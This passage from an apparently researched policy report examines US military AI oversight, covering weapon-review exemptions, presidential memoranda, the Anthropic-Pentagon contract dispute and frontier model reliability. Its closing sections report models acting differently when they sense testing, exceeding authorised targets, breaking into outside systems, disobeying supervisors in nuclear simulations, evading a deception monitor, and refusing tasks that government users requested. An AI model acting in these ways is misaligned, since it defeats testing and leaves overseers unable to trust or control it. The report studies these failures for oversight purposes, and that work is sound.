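|---|---|
| A drone that steers itself to a truck its operator has marked | Semi-autonomous, so exempt from senior review. |
| A drone that searches a road for any tank of a chosen model | Autonomous. It needs approval before development and again before it enters service. |
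| A supervised air defence battery that fires automatically at missiles heading for a staffed base | Autonomous but exempt. |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed ship from attacking drones | Autonomous but exempt. |
| A jammer that finds and disables enemy radios by itself | Autonomous but exempt, because it does no physical damage and does not target people. |
| Software that ranks buildings for officers to strike | Outside the directive, unless the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon system. |

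There is good reason to exempt air defences, because missiles can arrive within seconds and the exemption covers only weapons that aim at objects. But air defence has one of the worst records of error. The Patriots that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 had classified both as missiles, so limiting the exemption to weapons that aim at objects would not have saved the crews. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the exemption removes only the need for approval by the three senior officials.

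The semi-autonomous category is easier to abuse because it depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can act autonomously. The difference between the two modes may be a software setting. The directive requires commanders to get approval before changing how they use such a weapon, and officials to document each decision that a weapon is exempt. But outsiders cannot read those documents, and the temptation to change the setting will be greatest when an enemy jams the link to the operator.

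The last row of the table matters most for the war in Iran. Maven presents options to a person who decides, so the review for autonomous weapons would not normally apply to it. The Pentagon's strongest special check on autonomy therefore did not cover the software that reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The defence act for 2026 added an outside check. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the secretary must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, explain the reason for it, identify the weapon and give the expected duration. This resembles the reports on particular events that Ashley Deeks has proposed, although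 the weapon may already be in use when the committees learn of the waiver.

By March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to undergo the senior review. The process therefore had no record of success to compare with the Navy's. Officials were not necessarily evading the review. The armed forces may have proposed no weapon that needed it, partly because the prospect of review discouraged them.

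It is hard to tell how much has changed. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so its defence committees should know more than the public. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the legal and ethical dangers. Scharre (2023) singles out one practical improvement in the 2023 text, which is that the new working group can advise a service on whether its weapon needs approval.

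### From the Biden memorandum to the January strategy

In October 2024 President Biden extended the rules beyond weapons with National Security Memorandum 25. It applied mainly to the government, not companies, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The accompanying framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights or unlawfully discriminating against people.

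Many of these bans repeated existing law, but two went further. Agencies could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to judge whether civilians were present, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. They also had to keep a person involved in the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The ban on casualty estimates covered decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09 largely leaves out.

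The agencies also policed themselves under this framework. Their own chief AI officers could waive the minimum practices for risky uses, and no outside body could inspect a system. So when President Trump replaced the memorandum in 2026, the main things lost were written limits and the inventories and assessments that an outside body might one day have used.

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had already changed the department's priorities on 9 January 2026 with an AI strategy that treats military AI as a race decided by speed. The strategy tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

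In AI research, alignment means that a model pursues what its developers and users intend. Pentagon officials also use the word for agreement between offices. In the first sense, the sentence means that managers should field models that may not reliably do what commanders want. In the second, it means that they shouldn't wait for every office to agree, which is more reasonable but could still exclude an office that has found a fault. Either way, the strategy decides in advance something that should depend on the system, since an imperfect model that drafts supply requests wastes some time, while one that picks targets can kill people.

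The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements. Possible barriers include testing and certification. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive its requirements too. Congress might not hear about such a waiver, because the 2026 act refers to waivers issued under the directive itself. The January order also included a demand that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets the order as implying that the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints.

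The strategy's best-known target is to deploy the newest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. This is sensible for office work, because staff who wait a year for an approved model are using one that makes more mistakes. For critical uses, 30 days is very short. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 a day. Evaluators could easily run that many automated tests on written material, but not that many realistic exercises with live sensors, an opposing force and tired operators.

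### The June memorandum

NSPM-11, the June memorandum that replaced Biden's, is more careful than the January strategy. It requires AI in national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not built for. People can shape a steerable system's behaviour towards set objectives, and can monitor and correct a controllable one.

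These are good requirements, and robustness is especially useful because war often puts systems in conditions nobody planned for. But, like Directive 3000.09, the memorandum does not specify how reliable a system must be. It gave the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit common test methods. These could let one agency use another's results and make it harder for a programme to choose an easy test. But the agencies submitting the methods will also use the systems, and White House officials will review the methods before any publication.

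Horowitz finds more continuity than change, which is fair for the broad principles but less so for the details, since the Biden list of prohibited uses is gone. He also notes that the Pentagon was already expected to update Directive 3000.09, and that a clearer text would help because officials wrote the old one for internal use and the public now reads it closely. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco assesses the memorandum favourably for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that often presses the government for stronger AI rules.

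NSPM-11 gives each task a named official and usually a deadline, but no single office has to confirm that a system meets the four requirements before anyone uses it. Critics who say the memorandum names no responsible office are therefore only partly right. They are largely right that it provides no funding, since the planned test range and the work on new safety methods both depend on money that Congress has not yet provided. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

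NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and repairing malfunctions and attacks, but none of its public instructions use the term. The public text does not require units to report incidents, though the classified annex may. A unit whose model fails therefore has no evident obligation under the memorandum to warn other units that use the same model.

### Fewer people to check more systems

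The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, heads the Pentagon office with the best claim to independence. Congress created the office in 1983 because it distrusted tests run by the people buying the weapons. The director needs Senate confirmation, reports to Congress every year and does not answer to the acquisition managers. Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on this office. The director oversees the standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans for major programmes and decides when a changed system needs more tests.

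In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated other work and performed functions the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication probably did exist, because the services run their own tests, but they have few people whose job is to question the results. The office oversees more than 200 programmes, so the cut would leave it with less than one employee for every four programmes.

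The administration also cut staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, including at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had written into law in 2022. The nuclear Safety Board lost its quorum in a similar way. An office required by statute can still lose the people it needs to do its work.

New instructions make it harder for officials to object. In a memo of 5 November 2026 about weapons that shoot down drones, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo followed a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, and delays in countering them have real consequences.

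Keeping that record is a good idea and would help settle how much harm review delays cause. But Vincent describes no matching record of requests that officials approved and later regretted, so approving a faulty weapon might leave no evidence of a mistake, unlike blocking a sound one. Under the corrected memo, completed legal reviews also reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser to the task force, which exists to get the weapons into use.

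Hegseth is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and use large numbers of drones. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its planners intend to consult Congress, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports their view that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come. The command may well improve training and bring scattered expertise together, but it will also produce more weapons for a smaller testing office to assess.

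Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to speed up weapons reviews without making them less thorough. Review would then happen during development instead of after it. This suits AI, because a company can retrain a model before testers have finished with the previous version, and a fault found late may affect every version built since. But companies would use the advisers at their own discretion, and the advisers would add no oversight. An adviser who helped to design a system would also be a poor choice to judge it. The plan could make good reviews quicker, but somebody independent would still have to carry them out.

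### The missing revision

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had challenged the short timetable. Safety rules for weapons also protect the people who fire them, and in his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) expressed concern about the risk to American and allied forces. He asked what would protect those forces if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators.

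No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. Wood and Hamilton were still using the 2023 version as their main example on 23 September. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without releasing it. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know which of these happened.

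The same deadline applied to a new policy on AI in national security systems. That policy could matter more than the directive, because it would cover decision-support software. It is unclear whether officials have issued it or how closely it follows the civilian rules.

The delay also weakens Vinh Nguyen's proposal that Congress write the revised rules on autonomy into the next defence act. Legislators can codify the 2023 text or write their own rules, but they cannot openly debate an unpublished revision.

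Britain's Ministry of Defence has a broader policy. JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, from weapons to decision support and office tools. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, teams must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and the most serious risks go to senior officials or ministers. The directive would therefore clearly cover a British version of Maven, which in America falls into a gap between policies. But JSP 936 is also an internal policy, which the ministry applies to itself and can change without a vote in Parliament, and no outside inspector confirms that the assessments are sound.

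### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its 2027 defence bill. The bill would write into law a requirement for human judgement over the use of force, create a repository of AI incidents and prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons.

A statute would be harder to remove than Biden's limits, which lasted 20 months. The nuclear provision would also go further than an earlier defence act, which declared a policy of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. But if the provision on human judgement only repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels", the Pentagon will still decide what is appropriate.

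The repository could do the most to reduce accidents. Units could use a shared record to pass on warnings like the Israeli data that never reached the Patriot crew at Dhahran, if they report promptly and reporting does not end careers. The repository would count as outside oversight only if someone outside the Pentagon, such as a congressional committee or the GAO, could read the entries and check them against other evidence.

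The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Trump signed NSPM-11 the next day, so the committee could not respond to it. On 8 December the two chambers each released a new version, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that they had not settled all their differences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. Common standards could be useful there because the directive exempts many such weapons from senior review. Neither version was yet law, and the Senate committee's AI provisions could still change or disappear.

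A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would cover companies that supply models under Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have to disclose who can access a model's weights and whether the model has evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would also have to report thefts and other security incidents within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

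The bill was still a proposal in October. It would fill a gap, because the Pentagon did not build these models and a company may learn of a fault long before a military user does. But the information would go from the companies to the Pentagon. If a model failed on a classified network, the bill as Vincent describes it would not require the Pentagon to tell the company, another customer or the public.

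## Whether AI companies can limit military use by contract

A company that sells a model to the Pentagon can try to include limits on the model's use in the contract. Where no law applies and every reviewer works for the government, those terms may be the only limits that anyone outside the government sets. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on keeping two such limits, and the Pentagon responded by trying to bar the company from all defence work.

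### From the first contracts to the ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

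That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

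On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The war on Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running inside Maven. The formal designation is dated 3 March, and a day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

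### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The 2010 law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that it covers covert acts and not a supplier's openly stated terms, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

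The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing work the department considered authorised. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin had examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and she found no sign that anyone there suspected malice.

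The practical result is much like that of the courts' first orders in the spring, which MeriTalk summarised. Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts but can work with other agencies, and defence contractors may use Claude only outside their Pentagon work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision appears to have become public by early December.

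The lawsuits can protect a company like Anthropic from punishment for refusing a contract, but even a complete victory would not make the Pentagon accept its limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her first order did not require it to use Claude.

### The supplier clauses of the June memorandum

NSPM-11, the June memorandum, turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The text is ambiguous about whether the exception for government approval covers only modifications or also shutdowns. On the stricter reading, suppliers are barred from having any means of shutting down such a system.

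The rule restricts a company's ability to cut off its model, whether or not the company intends to do so. A company that supplies a copy of its model to run on government servers probably complies already. One that runs the model in its own cloud would have to give up some control, because it can cut off access even if it has promised not to. Under the rule, a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model cannot withdraw it and has to persuade the government to do so.

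The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The requirement also covers these companies' work as subcontractors. An agency can end a contract for default, if the supplier broke it, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

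These clauses do not expressly forbid limits on use. However, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the termination order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and after February few suppliers will interpret it differently. A company could argue that keeping an unreliable model out of a weapon follows the policy, because the same memorandum requires AI to be reliable, but the agency that wants the model would judge that argument.

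### Elected officials or the supplier

The government's main argument is that voters did not choose Anthropic to direct the armed forces, which extends its chain-of-command case against outside regulators to suppliers. Hegseth said in his announcement that the commander in chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The appeals court's majority similarly wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". The argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are reasonable, because another supplier might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, or change its terms after a change of owner.

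The other argument is that the limits could put soldiers' lives at risk. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If a ship faced more drones than its crew could handle one by one, an officer would hardly have time to call a company for permission. The worry has a precedent, since in 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

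Anthropic replies that it never sought a say in military operations. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to defence. He objects that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them yet, and says the Pentagon turned down an offer of joint research to improve them. He also argues that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a model can combine millions of records that each reveal little into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Because much of this is legal, a promise to obey the law does not rule it out.

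Anthropic's limit on weapons resembles a manufacturer's rating, such as a crane's maximum load, and the developer knows more than its customer about how the model fails. But a commander can exceed a crane's rating in an emergency and take the blame, whereas Anthropic wanted a prohibition with no such exception. The limit on surveillance, by contrast, is mostly a judgement about how much power a state should have over its citizens, which is a matter for Congress. Anthropic's best defence of that limit is that it was only declining to sell its model for that use.

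A company's refusal to sell amounts to a veto only if the customer cannot go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic had no veto, but its refusal would also have protected hardly anyone.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

The California case produced unusually detailed evidence, which the government did not rebut, about what Anthropic could do once Claude was running on Pentagon systems. The first four rows of the table come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the last two follow from how Anthropic supplies its models.

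| Action | Could Anthropic do it? |
|---|---|
| Read what Pentagon staff ask Claude | No. |
| See the risk scores that monitoring software gives each request | No. The software records them, but Anthropic has no access. |
| Alter a deployed model or shut it down | No. |
| Run or supervise the tests before deployment | No. The Pentagon and cloud companies do this, and Anthropic answers their questions. |
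| Train the next version to refuse certain tasks | Yes, but the Pentagon would test that version before using it. |
| Decline to supply the next version | Yes, unless the government compelled it. |

This evidence badly damaged the government's case. In mid-March Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and the government relied instead on the fear that the company might tamper with a future version. But the same evidence also undermines the limits as a safety measure, because a supplier that cannot see the requests cannot tell whether its customer is complying with the contract. It would probably have to learn of a breach from a partner company, a leak or a journalist.

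An Anthropic executive once asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. In a risk assessment, Michael counted the question against the company, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. This gives suppliers that want more government work a reason not to ask how the military uses their products.

Refusals trained into the model would work without anyone monitoring its use. The government feared such refusals most, with some reason, because a model that unexpectedly declines a task in combat is also unreliable. At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges treated AI's unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust its supplier. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had cited the same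 unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. If the company disclosed a refusal and the Pentagon tested it in advance, that would address much of the worry about sabotage, but the Pentagon would have to be willing to buy such a model.

The two limits also don't cover decision-support systems, the use in which mistaken strikes are best documented. Claude's work inside Maven therefore fell within Anthropic's terms. If Claude did contribute to an error in Iran, full compliance with the contract would not have prevented it.

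### What OpenAI and Google kept

OpenAI has published extracts from its Pentagon contract, which allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In March, after criticism, OpenAI added a term barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. That term directly addresses Amodei's example, although its scope depends heavily on how "intentional" is interpreted.

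The term on weapons is weaker because it relies on the Pentagon's own rules, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed. If so, the term would keep some value even if the Pentagon later loosened the directive.

OpenAI also said it would keep its models in the cloud, run its own safety filters and assign staff with security clearances to the work. In principle this is better than what Anthropic had, because someone at the company could notice a breach. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. The June memorandum is a more serious problem, because a filter that can block requests gives a supplier some capability to prevent use. It is unclear whether the government has approved OpenAI's filters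 or will ask the company to remove them.

Google appears to have kept less control over how its model is used. According to press reports in April, its agreement allows use for any lawful government purpose. The agreement also states that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and requires the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The statement of intended use might embarrass officials who ignored it, but it probably would not stop them.

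On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to bring AI onto its classified networks for lawful operational use: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. It is unknown how many of them kept any limits of their own, because some mainly supply chips or computing and the full contracts are not public.

The Pentagon needs only one capable supplier to accept its terms. If nine companies each had an 80 percent chance of holding to a limit, and decided independently, the chance that all nine would hold is 0.8^9, or about 13 percent. But companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and pressure from staff might make several firms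 hold out together. However, Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, which may deter other companies from holding out. The June memorandum also encourages agencies to adapt open-source models, whose developers have little practical control over how they are used.

If the most careful developer withdraws and the Pentagon puts a less reliable model into the same weapon, more people may die by mistake than if that developer had stayed and helped with testing. This is a reason for careful developers to continue working with the military, but any supplier could use the same argument to justify dropping its limits.

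A statute would prevent undercutting because it would apply to every supplier's model. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous system, intervene and switch to manual control. It would also require records of how the system selected its targets. An investigator could use those records after a mistaken strike, whereas Anthropic's contract gave nobody outside the government anything to inspect. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals, so much of the legal gap that Amodei described would remain.

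## What advanced AI adds to the risk and who would learn of a failure

A fault in older military software tends to stay the same until somebody fixes it. The Patriot's clock drifted at the same rate in every missile battery, so anyone who ran a battery for long enough could have found the error. Frontier models are harder to check because they do many tasks, change with each version and fail in ways that testers may not anticipate. If a model fails on a classified network, its developer may never find out.

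### How frontier models fail

Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context. Software that recognises targets well in clear weather may fail in fog, and a single successful field demonstration may not reveal this. Browne and Bailey were writing about narrow systems that do one job. Kane and Chaudhry add that such systems stay fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so the Pentagon can no longer test a system once and then use it indefinitely.

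Test results for one version of a model can be a poor guide to the next. A new version is usually better overall, but it can be worse at a particular task. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, beat its predecessor on the general index in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But it scored 14 points lower on one set of questions about software, because it more often left key facts out of its answers. An intelligence unit that had approved the older version for summarising files might not notice such a change. Versions can also improve sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

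Frontier models also give confident answers to questions they cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis measures the share of these questions on which a model guesses, which in November was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. If a model could correctly answer 700 of 1,000 questions about an enemy's equipment and guessed on 59 percent of the other 300, it would give 177 wrong answers, and an analyst would have no easy way to tell them from the 700 correct ones.

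Models may also behave differently when something in their surroundings suggests they are being tested. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect.

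*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some early evidence of how much a model's behaviour can change when its prompt says it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34 percent of runs of one task. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7 percent. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if a military model behaved the same way, testers could underestimate its rate of misconduct by a factor of nearly five.

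Developers can be surprised too, as OpenAI was in July 2026 when its own agents broke into another company's systems.

### What 30 days of testing can prove

The Pentagon's target for deploying a new frontier model is 30 days. To be 95 percent confident that the model fails in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for the nuclear weapons accidents. They would have to run 1,000 trials a day to finish within the target.

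Automated tests could reach that pace, but realistic exercises would be too slow. Ten exercises a day would give 300 in a month, and even if the system never failed, they would show only that its failure rate was below about 1 percent.

A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and if the developer corrects the fault, the count, strictly speaking, starts again. Even a model that is twice as reliable as required, failing on average once in 20,000 uses, has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Defenders of quick deployment can fairly object that a rule this strict would keep out many models that meet the standard.

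The trials must also resemble real use. If an enemy jams the sensors in 1 percent of missions and no trial includes jamming, a model that fails whenever its sensors are jammed could pass all 30,000 trials and still fail in at least 1 percent of missions. Testers need a wide variety of situations more than many runs of the same ones.

Even a proven failure rate of one in 10,000 might not be low enough. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Maven that gives a figure of 5,000 targets in one day. At that pace, one failure in 10,000 would mean one every two days. They also argue that hurried testing is self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and they stop using it.

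### Models in simulated crises

Most experiments on frontier models in military roles put them in imaginary crises, often involving nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use those weapons. The experiments are therefore mostly relevant to models that write the assessments and options a leader reads.

The largest experiment comes from CSIS and the company Scale AI. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the country each model was advising and some of the wording. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. They chose a nuclear threat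 or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model, but every model chose actual use in less than 2 percent.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent the five answers were a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear choices. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

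This experiment also shows why tests need varied scenarios. It produced more than twelve times as many responses as the 30,000 trials above, but answers to the same scenario resemble each other, so Jensen and colleagues rightly treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. Even if a model had handled all 76 escalation scenarios perfectly, testers could have concluded only that it would fail in fewer than about 4 percent of such situations.

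Another experiment from August found that a model's advice can depend on language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons, with 30 runs for each combination of model, situation and language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. It launched in 93 percent of the English runs when told to do all its reasoning in English, and in 37 percent when told to do it in Japanese. Two allied headquarters working in different languages could therefore get opposite advice from the same model.

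*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (May 2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models tested escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. One reached the highest level of escalation while producing few detected lies, so a monitor that looks only for deception would have missed it. *ARMOR 2025* (May 2026) tested 21 models on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules, and found systematic failures. Ordinary safety benchmarks do not cover these rules, so a good score on those benchmarks is little evidence that a model will follow them.

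*WARBENCH* (March 2026) found that the quality of models' decisions collapsed in cities, in mountains and when one side was much stronger. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the legal violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent. Small models built for portable hardware often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas, with no sign that they had identified these as protected. The large commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, so a commander who depended on one could lose the use of it in the middle of an operation.

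In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports their use in 95 percent of games, presumably because it counts a game if either side used them. GPT-5.2 seldom used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

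*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two older experiments with similar results. All five models in a 2024 study escalated, though they seldom used nuclear weapons. In a 2025 study of 12 models, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

Critics have good reasons to think such simulations exaggerate escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Models trained on these texts will naturally escalate. Panda and Reddie conclude that the games show how models behave, not how people would. This is a strong objection to using models to predict what human leaders would do,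 but it is less reassuring about models that advise those leaders, because they learned from the same texts.

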